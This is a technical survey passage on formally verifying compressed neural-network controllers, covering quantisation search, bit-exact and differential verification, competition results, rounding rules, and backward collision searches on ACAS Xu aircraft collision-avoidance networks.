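Matos and colleagues start from the decisions. Their tool, CEG4N, looks for the smallest number of bits in each layer that leaves the network's highest-scoring output unchanged:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, finds short formats that give the right answers on a small list of inputs.
2. A program verifier searches a region around each of several chosen inputs for a point where the original and the reduced network disagree.
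3. If it finds such a point, the tool adds the point to the list and starts again.

For five aircraft collision avoidance networks, CEG4N found formats with 5 to 14 bits per layer, and on average 7 to 10. These are much shorter than Aster's formats, partly because CEG4N requires the compressed network to make the same decisions, not to compute accurate scores. Its guarantee is also narrower, as it covers only the regions around six or seven chosen inputs per network, and decisions elsewhere can change. On a small flower-recognition network, accuracy fell from 93% to 83%, even though CEG4N had proved the two versions equivalent in its chosen regions. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the verifier ran out of time whenever all 784 pixels could vary.

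CEG4N also rounds only the weights and biases. The program it verifies still calculates in 64-bit floating point, so the proof doesn't cover a chip that uses integers throughout.

For a controller on a grid, checking every grid point can replace the verifier in this loop. The resulting controller is then correct on the whole grid, and this guarantee covers the integer arithmetic if the check runs the integer program.

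A network that passes the check with six bits may fail it with seven, so such a search can't safely skip the higher precisions. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) showed this for robustness, the property that small changes to the input don't change the answer. The same can happen to a single decision. If two actions score 2.7 and 2.3, rounding to whole numbers gives 3 and 2, which preserves the order. Rounding to the nearest half is more precise but gives 2.5 for both, and the tie may go to the wrong action. Engineers should therefore run the check for every format they consider.

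### Verifying the integer program itself

A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't determine what an integer program will output, because the program rounds after every layer. Some verifiers therefore model each operation bit by bit. For example, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) converts a network's C code to fixed-point operations with precisely defined behaviour and passes the result to a solver.

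Verifying the bit-exact network is harder in theory than verifying the idealised one. For ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check once found. Teuber and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić that the bit-exact problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe this class of problems is larger than NP. Later tools translate fixed-point arithmetic into mixed-integer linear programs so that they can use highly optimised solvers, but this doesn't remove the worst case.

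Enumeration avoids the difficulty on a small grid, and integer arithmetic usually makes it faster.

### Neurons made of truth tables and logic gates

The lowest precision is one bit per number, as in a binarised network, where every weight and activation is either −1 or 1. Each neuron counts the inputs that match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. The small aircraft network's 10,500 weights would then take 1.3 kB, but the network would probably make many more errors or need many more neurons.

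A neuron whose inputs and output are single bits can also be written as a truth table, which lists the output for each combination of inputs. With k inputs, the table has 2^k entries, so it takes four bits for two inputs and 64 bits for six. A table for 50 inputs would be impractically large, so networks of truth tables give each neuron only a few inputs. But each neuron can compute any function of those inputs, not only a weighted sum with a threshold.

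*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each neuron has two inputs and is one of the 16 possible logic gates, such as AND or XOR. The connections are random and stay fixed. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, so ordinary training methods can adjust the weights. After training, each neuron keeps a single gate. Each possible answer has its own group of output bits, and the network chooses the answer whose group has the most ones.

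The inputs have to be bits too. Kresse and colleagues use a thermometer code, which represents a number by the answers to "is it at least 1?", "is it at least 2?" and so on. In this code the braking controller becomes very simple. Let Vₖ mean "the speed is at least k" and Dₙ mean "the distance is at least n". The car should brake if any of these seven conditions holds:

V₁ and not D₁, V₂ and not D₃, V₃ and not D₆, V₄ and not D₁₀, V₅ and not D₁₅, V₆ and not D₂₁, V₇ and not D₂₈.

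Seven gates test the conditions and six OR gates combine them. At four bits each, the 13 gates take 52 bits. That total doesn't include the connections or the 14 comparisons that produce the input bits, so on an ordinary processor the 45-bit integer network is smaller. On an FPGA or a custom chip, the connections are wires and the gates run directly as hardware.

Logic gates suit SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A gate c = "a and not b" becomes three short conditions: c implies a, c implies not b, and "a and not b" implies c. The solver also needs conditions that rule out impossible inputs, such as a distance that is at least 28 but less than 21. The gates involve no rounding or overflow, so the conditions describe the circuit's behavior exactly.

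Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets about people, including credit and income records. They then asked whether changing only a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, could change an answer the network had given with high confidence. This is harder than checking one input at a time because it covers every possible pair of inputs. For each network, the solver searched for the lowest confidence level above which changing the attribute never changes the answer. It finished within eight hours for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer trained on German credit data, which has 16 attributes, at least seven more than any of the other datasets.

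These results show that a solver can prove properties of small gate networks over all their inputs, but none of the networks was a controller. A controller distilled into gates would still need the full check or a SAT proof against its table. The check must use the finished network, because replacing each mixture of gates with a single gate can change some answers.

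## Proving correctness when there are too many inputs to enumerate

A graphics processor can check every combination of five 8-bit inputs in about two hours, but five 16-bit inputs have too many combinations to check. Enumeration also doesn't work for a controller that passes measurements to its network without rounding them. In both cases engineers need a verifier, a program that analyzes a whole region of inputs at once, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the required property and tries to prove that there is none.

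### How a verifier handles a region

The previous sections used a neuron that switches on only between grid speeds. Its input is

g(v) = ReLU(v − 2) − 2·ReLU(v − 2.5).

Suppose an engineer wants a proof that g doesn't exceed 1 at any real speed from 0 to 7. The true maximum is ½, at v = 2.5, but the verifier isn't given this information.

It starts by passing bounds through the network. Since v − 2 lies between −2 and 5, the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 5, and the second outputs something between 0 and 4.5. The upper bound on g is therefore 5 − 2·0 = 5. This bound is too loose to prove anything because it combines the first ReLU's output at v = 7 with the second's output at speeds up to 2.5.

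A better bound keeps track of how each output depends on v. Stable neurons need no approximation. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative l to a positive u, the verifier replaces h = ReLU(z) with three linear conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle that contains every possible pair of z and h, plus some impossible ones. For the first ReLU, the upper edge is 5v/7. Solving a linear program then shows that g is at most about 1.79, which is much closer but still above 1.

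The verifier now splits the first ReLU into two cases. If it is off, then v ≤ 2 and g is at most 0. If it is on, its output is exactly v − 2, and the linear program has a maximum of ½. In both cases g stays below 1, which completes the proof without splitting the second ReLU. Verification works the same way for large networks, except that one split often leads to others and the verifier has to prove the bound in every branch.

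Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of linear programs. A zonotope represents every value in the network as a linear formula over shared variables between −1 and 1, such as v = 3.5 + 3.5e. Each undecided ReLU adds a variable for its approximation error. The bounds are then sums of coefficients, which are quick to compute.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or no, given enough time. Triangles alone are sound but incomplete, since they would leave the question about g open at 1.79. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the linear program is exact. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool PyRAT, which its developers describe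 as sound and complete for ReLU networks.

### Why the problem is hard, and why few inputs help

Finding an input that breaks a property is NP-complete. It can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode the puzzle.

For the condition "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, requiring a − ReLU(2a − 1) to be zero forces a to be 0 or 1. A puzzle made of such conditions has a solution exactly when all these outputs can be zero at once. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The competition uses 100 networks of this type to test verifiers for bugs, because the organisers know the right answers in advance.

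The encoding needs one input for each variable, but a controller has only a few inputs. The on-off states of 50 neurons in a first layer could form 2^50 combinations, or about a million billion. Each neuron switches along a flat surface, and 50 such surfaces cut a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so with five inputs no more than that many combinations can occur. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the width of the network, as in the tree conversion of Chang and colleagues.

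The polynomial bound is still too loose to estimate running time. For six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, it allows about 10^38 pieces. But with few inputs, the verifier can also make progress by splitting the box instead of the neurons. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, whereas halving the ranges of all 784 pixels in a small image would give 2^784. In each smaller box, more neurons keep the same state throughout.

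### Where the leading verifiers stand

In the yearly competition, each tool gets a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, placed first among the seven ranked tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

It won again in 2026, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI model Claude writing the code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726.

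The aircraft benchmark has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and 186 properties to check. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools checked all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The next table compares this with other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
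|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Photographs, networks trained for robustness | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 |

The photograph benchmarks exclude many easy questions, so these figures understate how often a verifier succeeds on an ordinary image. For controllers the size of the aircraft networks, the best tools now prove or disprove typical input-output properties in minutes. PyRAT's result on the drone shows that having few inputs doesn't guarantee such speed.

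A verifier can also be wrong. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but have no comparable test for a claimed proof. In the long term, they aim to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

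Rounding also affects counterexamples. If the organisers run the network on a tool's counterexample and the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool that reported a proof.

### Does the compressed network agree with the original?

The competition's aircraft questions each concern a single network. After pruning or weight quantisation, engineers have two networks, the original and the compressed one, and want to know whether they agree throughout a region. Exact equivalence extends the first section's score equality from the grid to every real-valued input in the region, and equality of the top action does the same for action equality. Equivalence within a tolerance ε relaxes exact equivalence by allowing each score to differ by up to ε.

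Lossless pruning leaves a network's outputs unchanged in exact arithmetic, but most other compression changes them on almost every input. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks always choose the same top action is as hard as ordinary verification, and they cite the same result for deciding whether the networks' outputs always agree within a tolerance.

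An ordinary verifier can answer these questions if engineers join the two networks into one large network that outputs the difference. But the verifier then approximates each half separately. Suppose the speed v is between 1.5 and 3.5, and rounding changes a neuron from ReLU(v − 2.5) to ReLU(v − 2.4). Both neurons can be on or off in this range. A verifier that uses zonotopes gives each neuron an error band about half a unit wide and treats the two errors as unrelated. It therefore computes that the second output minus the first lies between −0.495 and 0.6.

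A joint analysis uses the fact that the two inputs always differ by 0.1. A ReLU never increases a difference or reverses its sign, so the output difference is between 0 and 0.1. The separate analysis overestimates the largest difference by a factor of six in a single neuron, and the overestimate grows in later layers.

A differential verifier therefore tracks the difference itself. If h is the original layer's input, δ is the difference between the two networks' inputs to that layer, and W, b and W′, b′ are their weights and biases, then the difference after the linear step is

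(W − W′)h + W′δ + (b − b′).

Compression usually changes most weights only slightly, so the first and last terms are small. The middle term carries forward the difference from earlier layers.

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes to bound the difference between two networks' outputs. Each pair of corresponding neurons can be in one of nine combinations of "always on", "always off" and "undecided". Six of these have a formula that adds no new error, and the other three need one new error variable. If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the input box and repeats the analysis on each half. The method is sound, but it isn't guaranteed to be complete because it splits only inputs.

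For equivalence within a tolerance, a method that uses the similarity between the networks had a median speed-up over earlier tools of more than 10× in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5× in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300×.

However, tracking the difference between the original and compressed networks' outputs doesn't help prove that both networks always choose the same action. A bound on that difference guarantees the same action only where the original network's top action leads the runner-up by enough, and the proof must also cover inputs where that lead is almost 0.

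Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the two networks to agree only where the original is confident, for example where it gives its choice a probability of at least 90%. The chosen action's logit then exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the networks' outputs can differ somewhat without changing the choice. VeryDiff proved this property in more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN. For a controller, the excluded inputs are those near the boundaries between actions, where compression is most likely to cause errors, so this proof can't replace the full check.

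### Boundaries that move between grid points

Continuous equivalence can also fail when the compressed controller is correct at every grid point, as with the two-neuron braking network from the pruning section. At v = 4, the original network starts coasting at d = 9.5 and the pruned one at d = 9.75. At d = 9.6, the original coasts while the pruned network brakes, so a verifier would correctly report that the networks are not equivalent.

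The boundaries differ most at speeds of 2.5 and 5.5, where they are one unit of distance apart. The networks disagree on about 0.8% of the area formed by real speeds from 0 to 7 and real distances from 0 to 31, but no grid point lies where they disagree.

The table has no entry for d = 9.6, so the networks' disagreement there doesn't show which one is right. Without a rounding layer, engineers need to determine from the car's behavior whether both actions are safe at that point.

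A proof within a tolerance is still useful for this pair. The two networks' coast scores differ by at most 1 everywhere in the box, and the brake score is always 0, so the networks must agree wherever the original's coast score is above 1 or below −1. This covers all but 15 of the 256 grid points, and enumeration can check the other 15. On a large grid, combining such a proof with enumeration could reduce the number of points to run if the tolerance is small compared with most margins.

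### Reusing the proof of the original network

Often engineers only need to know whether a property they proved of the original network still holds for the compressed one, not whether the two networks agree. Redoing the proof from scratch repeats a lot of work, because most of its branches will close for the same reasons as before.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses those reasons. The tool verifies the original network by splitting neurons into on and off cases, and records why each branch closed. Suppose a branch assumes that three neurons are off, and the linear program finds that no input there can violate the property. The tool then drops one assumption at a time and checks whether the contradiction remains. If "the first neuron is off" is enough to rule out a violation, the tool stores only that assumption. The stored reason is called a minimal unsatisfiable core, meaning that no smaller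 part of it would be enough.

After compression, the tool checks each stored core against the new weights. If a core still gives a contradiction, the tool closes every branch that contains it. If not, the tool searches those branches again. If the original network had a counterexample, the search begins in the branch where it was found.

| | Aircraft networks | Digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45, with 300 hidden neurons each | 8, from 2 layers of 10 neurons to 12 of 15, with two wider ones of up to 2 layers of 100 |
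| Compression | Weight quantisation | Pruning of 20% of connections |
| Properties | 2 on each network | 4 images for each network |
| Cores that survived | All of them in 17.4% of cases, at least 95% in another 76.8% | At least 80% of them in 47.2% of cases, under 20% in 16.7% |
| Previously unsolved cases now solved | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |

Reusing a proof works much better after rounding than after pruning, probably because rounding leaves most neurons switching at nearly the same inputs. In three of the pruning cases, the old cores guided the search poorly and made it much slower. The speed-ups are measured against the same basic solver without stored cores. Li and Li chose an ordinary linear programming solver to isolate the effect of reuse, and they acknowledge that overall performance may be unsatisfactory. Since the best competition tools solve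 the aircraft problems in under two minutes, reuse matters more for networks on which a new proof takes hours.

The result is a proof of the chosen property, not of equivalence. The proof also treats the rounded weights as real numbers, so a controller on a chip that rounds after every layer still needs a bit-exact proof or a run on that chip.

### Certificates that give only a probability

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the guarantee. Their tool certifies that the scores of the original and compressed networks differ by at most ε on at least a given share of a region, such as 99.99%, rather than on all of it. They argue that rejecting a compressed network because of a few rare inputs can waste a good design.

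SimCert tracks the difference between the original and compressed networks through their layers. Where pruning removed a neuron, it adds one that outputs zero so that the layers match. This gives two linear functions of the input that bound the true difference from below and above. SimCert then bounds the probability that either function falls outside the range from −ε to ε. For this step, the earlier tool PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how widely a quantity can range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and gives a tighter bound when the difference is usually small.

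The image experiments measured how far selected pixels could change before the certificate failed. At a probability of 99.99%, SimCert allowed changes 53% and 44% larger than PROVEN did on two digit-recognition networks with three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, respectively. On the 45 aircraft networks, SimCert generally gave narrower ranges for the probability.

SimCert, which gives up certainty, had a smaller advantage over NeuroDiff, a verifier that covers every input. The test used a photograph network with five layers of 2,048 neurons. After pruning removed 1% to 15% of the network, SimCert allowed changes only 9% to 20% larger than NeuroDiff did.

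Both inequalities can also be very loose. In one example with a single input x, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the lower function is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper one is 0.03x + 0.40 and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of 13.9% and Bernstein's 23.6%. A direct calculation from the same two functions guarantees 77.8%, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56.

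A probabilistic guarantee, like average accuracy, is too weak for a controller that must be right at every grid point. SimCert's certificate doesn't limit the number of wrong grid points, because it measures volume and a single point has none. A network could exceed the tolerance in a tiny neighbourhood of every grid point and still pass. SimCert is better suited to comparing compressed candidates before the exact check than to replacing it.

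### When a region proof gives more than enumeration

A region proof covers measurements between grid points, so the controller can use the network without a rounding layer. It can also show that small sensor errors don't change an action inside a region, which enumerating the grid can't. Its running time depends on the network and the region, not on how many values the sensor can report.

A region proof can also establish action equality on a grid that is too large to enumerate. Engineers divide the grid into boxes in which the table always gives the same action, then prove that the network gives that action throughout each box. Each box must end at its outermost grid points. At v = 4, one box covers distances from 0 to 9, where the target policy is to brake, and another covers 10 to 31, where it is to coast. Neither box includes the gap between 9 and 10, so the network may switch from braking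 to coasting anywhere in that gap.

The leaves of an exact decision tree are such boxes, so the 15-leaf tree for the braking example requires 15 proofs instead of 256 runs. A box that spans several grid values also contains the real inputs between them, and the verifier may find a counterexample there even if the network is correct at every grid point in the box. Engineers can then split the box between two grid values and try again. In the worst case, they must split until each box is a single point, which is slower than ordinary enumeration. The method therefore works well for tables with large uniform regions and badly for irregular ones, like that of the aircraft controller, whose tree had one leaf for every five states.

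On a grid small enough to enumerate, a region proof usually establishes less than enumeration does. It may time out, and it usually doesn't cover the chip's arithmetic. It also covers only the properties someone wrote down, while a single enumeration can compare every action with the table. If the controller rounds its inputs, a region proof also checks inputs the network never receives, so it can reject a network that makes no mistakes on the inputs it does receive.

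## Inputs between grid points and the behaviour of the controlled system

In the braking example, a controller can be correct at every grid point and still drive the car into the wall. Suppose the car is 5.6 units from the wall at speed 3. The controller follows the target policy, "coast whenever allowed", and rounds the distance to the nearest whole number before looking up an action.

| Real distance | Rounded distance | Speed | Action |
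|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 6 | 3 | coast |
| 2.6 | 3 | 3 | brake |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | brake |
| −0.4 | | 1 | crash |

All three actions are correct for the rounded state, so the full check finds no error. Because speeds are whole numbers, the car's true distance from the wall stays 0.4 units below the rounded distance. The target policy brings every moving car to a rounded distance of exactly 0, so every moving car whose distance has a fractional part above one half crashes.

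If the controller rounds down instead, it treats a distance of 5.6 as 5 and brakes, and the car stops 0.6 units from the wall. Rounding down never overestimates the distance, so no car that starts from a winnable rounded state crashes.

If speeds can also be fractions, the controller has to round them up. At d = 6 and v = 3.4, a controller that rounds the speed down to 3 coasts, and the car crashes three steps later, whereas one that rounds it up to 4 brakes and the car stops in time.

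### Making an action valid for a whole cell

The states that round to the same grid point form its cell. Rounding the distance down and the speed up works because less distance and more speed are always worse, so each grid point is the worst state in its cell. Many systems have no such worst state. For an aircraft, for example, an intruder slightly to the left is not always more or less dangerous than one slightly to the right.

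The general remedy is the one behind the abstractions in the first section, where the table lists an action only if it is acceptable from every state in the cell. Reissig and colleagues call the necessary link between the real system and its finite model a feedback refinement relation. For a rounding rule q that gives one grid point per state, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states it as two conditions on every real state x:

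1. Every action that the finite model offers at q(x) is possible at x.
2. If such an action takes the system from x to x′, the finite model lists q(x′) among the next states of q(x).

To meet condition 2, the synthesis program calculates, for each cell and action, a set containing every state the system could reach in one step, and lists all cells that overlap this set. In the braking example with fractional speeds, the cell of d = 10 and v = 4 contains distances from 10 up to 11 and speeds above 3 and up to 4. If the car coasts, its next distance is at least 6 and below 8, so the model must include the cells for both d = 6 and d = 7. Both are winnable at speed 4, so the table can still allow coasting.

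The specification must also account for inputs between grid points, so a run of the finite model counts as correct only if every real run through the same cells is correct. This rules out the crash in the example. With whole-number speeds, rounding to the nearest grid distance satisfies both conditions above, since each cell moves as a block. But the cell around d = 0 extends from −0.5 to 0.5, and half of it lies behind the wall, so the finite model must treat d = 0 as a crash. All the braking thresholds then move one unit away from the wall, and the winning set shrinks from 200 points to 192. The new controller brakes at a rounded distance of 6 and speed 3, and the car stops in time. Rounding down keeps all 200 points, so the choice of rounding rule affects the size of the winning set as well as safety.

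Reissig and colleagues prove that if a controller C meets the specification on such a finite model, C(q(x)) meets it on the real system. They also prove that no weaker relation gives this guarantee for every controller. The proof doesn't depend on how C is stored, so it also covers a compressed controller that chooses the same actions.

The guarantee holds only for the rounding rule used in the synthesis, so engineers should treat the rule as part of the controller and keep both under the same version control. If a software update replaces rounding down with a standard rounding function, the proof no longer applies, even though the network still passes the check at every grid point.

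Feedback refinement also suits small chips, because the chip needs only the compressed controller and the rounding step. With older relations between a system and its finite model, the controller may need the exact state or may have to store the finite model. Such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions, so storing it would cancel any saving from compression.

### When the sensor is wrong

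A sensor error can push a measurement into the neighbouring cell, and near a cell boundary even a tiny error can do this. Reissig and colleagues therefore require an action to work for every grid point that the sensor might report.

A small example shows that treating measurement error as a disturbance of the system's motion is not enough. A controller has to bring the system to a goal, but its sensor can confuse two states, b and c. Input 1 reaches the goal from b, and input 0 reaches it from c. If the system is in c and the sensor keeps reporting b, the controller keeps choosing input 1 and the system stays in c forever. This failure does not appear when the error is modelled as a disturbance, because the system then really moves to b and the controller sees the true state.

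Sensor errors can also lead the controller to grid points outside the winning set. Suppose the braking car's distance sensor is off by up to 0.3, and the controller subtracts 0.3 before rounding down so that it never overestimates the distance. At d = 6.1 and v = 3, the sensor may read 6.4. The controller rounds 6.1 down to 6 and coasts, which is safe. At the next step the car is at 3.1, but the sensor may read 2.8, which the controller reduces to 2.5 and rounds down to 2. The table marks a crash as unavoidable at distance 2 and speed 3, although the real car can still stop if it brakes.

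A controller that brakes at all 56 unwinnable points handles this correctly. A compressed controller that leaves those points undefined to save memory may coast. Before engineers leave the points undefined, they need to show that sensor errors cannot lead the controller to one of them.

### Searching backwards from collisions

The aircraft tables don't require an action to be safe for a whole cell, so checking safety means analysing the networks and the moving aircraft together. Bak and Tran did this for the 45 networks of the early ACAS Xu prototype.

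The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the controlled aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart. A collision means that they come within 500 feet horizontally when no vertical separation is left, which is known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

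Bak and Tran also round the state rather than the network's inputs. The state consists of the relative position in x and y coordinates, the heading and the two speeds. They then calculate the network's inputs from the middle of the cell. In these coordinates, one second of flight under a fixed advisory is a linear operation, so the program can calculate exactly which states lead to a given set of states.

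The search runs backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into cells, with a separate copy for each advisory that could have led there.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under that advisory.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in this earlier set. Keep the parts where the network gives the advisory in question and discard the rest.
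4. Repeat from step 2 with the parts that remain. If they reach the starting distance, a path to a collision exists. If nothing remains, this cell is unreachable.

In the braking example, one possible crash is at d = −0.4 and v = 1. One step earlier the car was at d = 0.6, and it either coasted at speed 1 or braked from speed 2. With rounding to the nearest whole number, the controller reads 0.6 as 1, which makes it coast at speed 1 and brake at speed 2. Both histories are therefore possible, and the backward search continues until it eventually reaches d = 5.6 and v = 3. With rounding down, the controller reads 0.6 as 0 and brakes at speed 1, which rules out coasting. Braking from speed 2 remains possible, but it leads back only to states such as d = 2.6 at v = 3 and d = 5.6 at v = 4, from which no controller could stop the car.

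Searching backwards saves work because most encounters never come near a collision. A forward search has to follow them all.

### What the two theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, the system with the rounding step never collides if the search finds no path to any collision cell. Any collision path would end in one of these cells, and the search would trace it back step by step to its start.

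When the search does find a path, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, they halve the cell sizes and search again. By the completeness theorem, this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a real collision under the original networks.

Both theorems have limits:

- A proof covers only the controller that rounds, with the cell sizes used in the proof. The original networks may still collide.
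- The argument for completeness is practical only if a small ball of starting states around the collision path receives the same advisories and also collides. Otherwise it relies on the fact that a computer has finitely many floating-point numbers, and the program might have to split cells down to the last digit.
- A path could in theory run backwards forever without reaching a starting state. Bak and Tran did not observe this.
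- The analysis checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 1,200 feet per second each cover 2,400 feet between checks, while the collision zone is only 1,000 feet wide. They could pass through it unnoticed. Bak and Tran point to known methods that would extend the analysis to continuous time.

The last limit affects proofs of safety but not the collisions found, because a collision reproduced by replay is real regardless of what happens between the other checks.

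### Collisions within a minute

For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Combining 4 positions, 11 speeds of the own aircraft, 12 speeds of the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for the altitude gap (constant or closing) gives 1,267,200 starting partitions. They ran the search on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

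| Speed of own aircraft, in feet per second | Result |
|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | Real collisions of the original networks, usually within a minute |
| 1,000–1,200 | Rounded system proved safe in about 32 minutes, with 3.7 million partitions |
| 950–1,000 | Real collision of the original networks at 964 |

In one collision, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still pass within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

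In a more worrying case, the own aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path and the network turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. Developers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce the total number of collisions in simulation, so a system can do well on this measure while causing some new ones.

Random simulation found these cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of the two altitude cases, under the same ideal assumptions.

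| | Level flight | Closing altitude gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in an unsafe run | 452 feet per second | 343 feet per second |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 882 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

With a closing altitude gap, 0.07 unsafe runs per batch is about seven in 150 million runs. A team that ran a single batch would most likely have found none and might have concluded that this case was safe. The simulated collisions in level flight also came from a narrow range of conditions. The own aircraft was slow and the intruder always flew faster than 927 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second.

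### Faults of the network and faults of the table

Bak and Tran blame the compression in their paper's title, but they ran only the networks and never the original table. A collision could have at least three causes. The network may differ from the table, the table may specify a bad action, or the design may have a flaw, such as too short a range. Exact compression removes only the first cause.

The individual collisions don't show whether the original table would have avoided them. When the network issues a turn advisory at the first opportunity and the aircraft still collide, a table with the same range might do no better. In the collision with the slow intruder, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the collision. A network can easily give different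 outputs for the two values, although they describe the same direction. But the direction directly behind the aircraft is also a natural dividing line between left and right turns, so the table might switch there too.

Rerunning each collision from the same starting state, with the table choosing the advisories, would separate the causes by showing whether the aircraft still collide. Outside researchers could not do this without the unreleased training data, which Jia and Rinard also lacked. Bak and Tran's study therefore shows that these networks are unsafe, but does not show that compression made them unsafe.

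The available comparisons between tables and networks are less direct. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table had about as many near-collisions as the final networks, which suggests that an exact copy of the table would not have been free of collisions. However, those simulations included sensor noise, so the table's collisions may have a different cause from those in Bak and Tran's ideal conditions.

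In their 2021 work on probabilistic guarantees, Katz and colleagues compared a network with its table for VerticalCAS, an open-source system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. The calculated collision probabilities were slightly higher for the network than for the table. However, the network's figures are upper bounds that include some deliberate pessimism, while the table's are interpolated estimates, so the difference could come from the method of calculation instead of the network.

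The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites formal verification of ACAS X itself and separate work on neural networks. Proofs about each can't replace running both controllers on the same encounters. This can be done with open-source systems such as VerticalCAS, whose tables anyone can recompute in a few minutes.

It makes sense to analyse the table and its rounding rule before compressing the table exactly. Bak and Tran's search uses only the controller's outputs, so it works equally well with a table, a decision tree or a network with exceptions. If the table passes, the compressed controller does too, because it chooses the same action at every grid point, as long as both round inputs in the same way. If the search finds a collision, engineers should correct the table before compressing it.

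### Searching forwards

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) use a network verifier to find which advisories a network can give in each part of the state space, then calculate all the states that the aircraft could reach under any of these advisories. If none of those states is a collision, the real system is safe, provided that the aircraft move within the assumed limits.

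The proofs cover the original networks at every real-valued input, so the controller doesn't need to round its position or heading. The method can also account for ranges of turn rates, pilot delay and sensor errors. However, the calculated sets contain states the system can't reach, so the analysis may report a collision that could never happen.

They applied it to VerticalCAS and to HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that fixes the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran ran their own method at the same speeds for comparison.

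| | Forward search | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each network | 5 layers of 25 neurons | 6 layers of 50 neurons |
| Controller covered | The network without rounding of position or heading | The network with a rounded state |
| Turn rates | Can include a range for each advisory | One exact value for each advisory |
| Partitions | 74 million | 38,400 |
| Computing time | 227 CPU hours | 60.6 seconds |

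If the backward search kept all 128 virtual processors busy for 60.6 seconds, it used about 2.2 processor hours. Its advantage is then closer to a factor of 100 than to the 13,500 obtained by dividing the reported times, which are in different units. Much of that advantage comes from the rounding step, as in Jia and Rinard's comparison with ReluVal.

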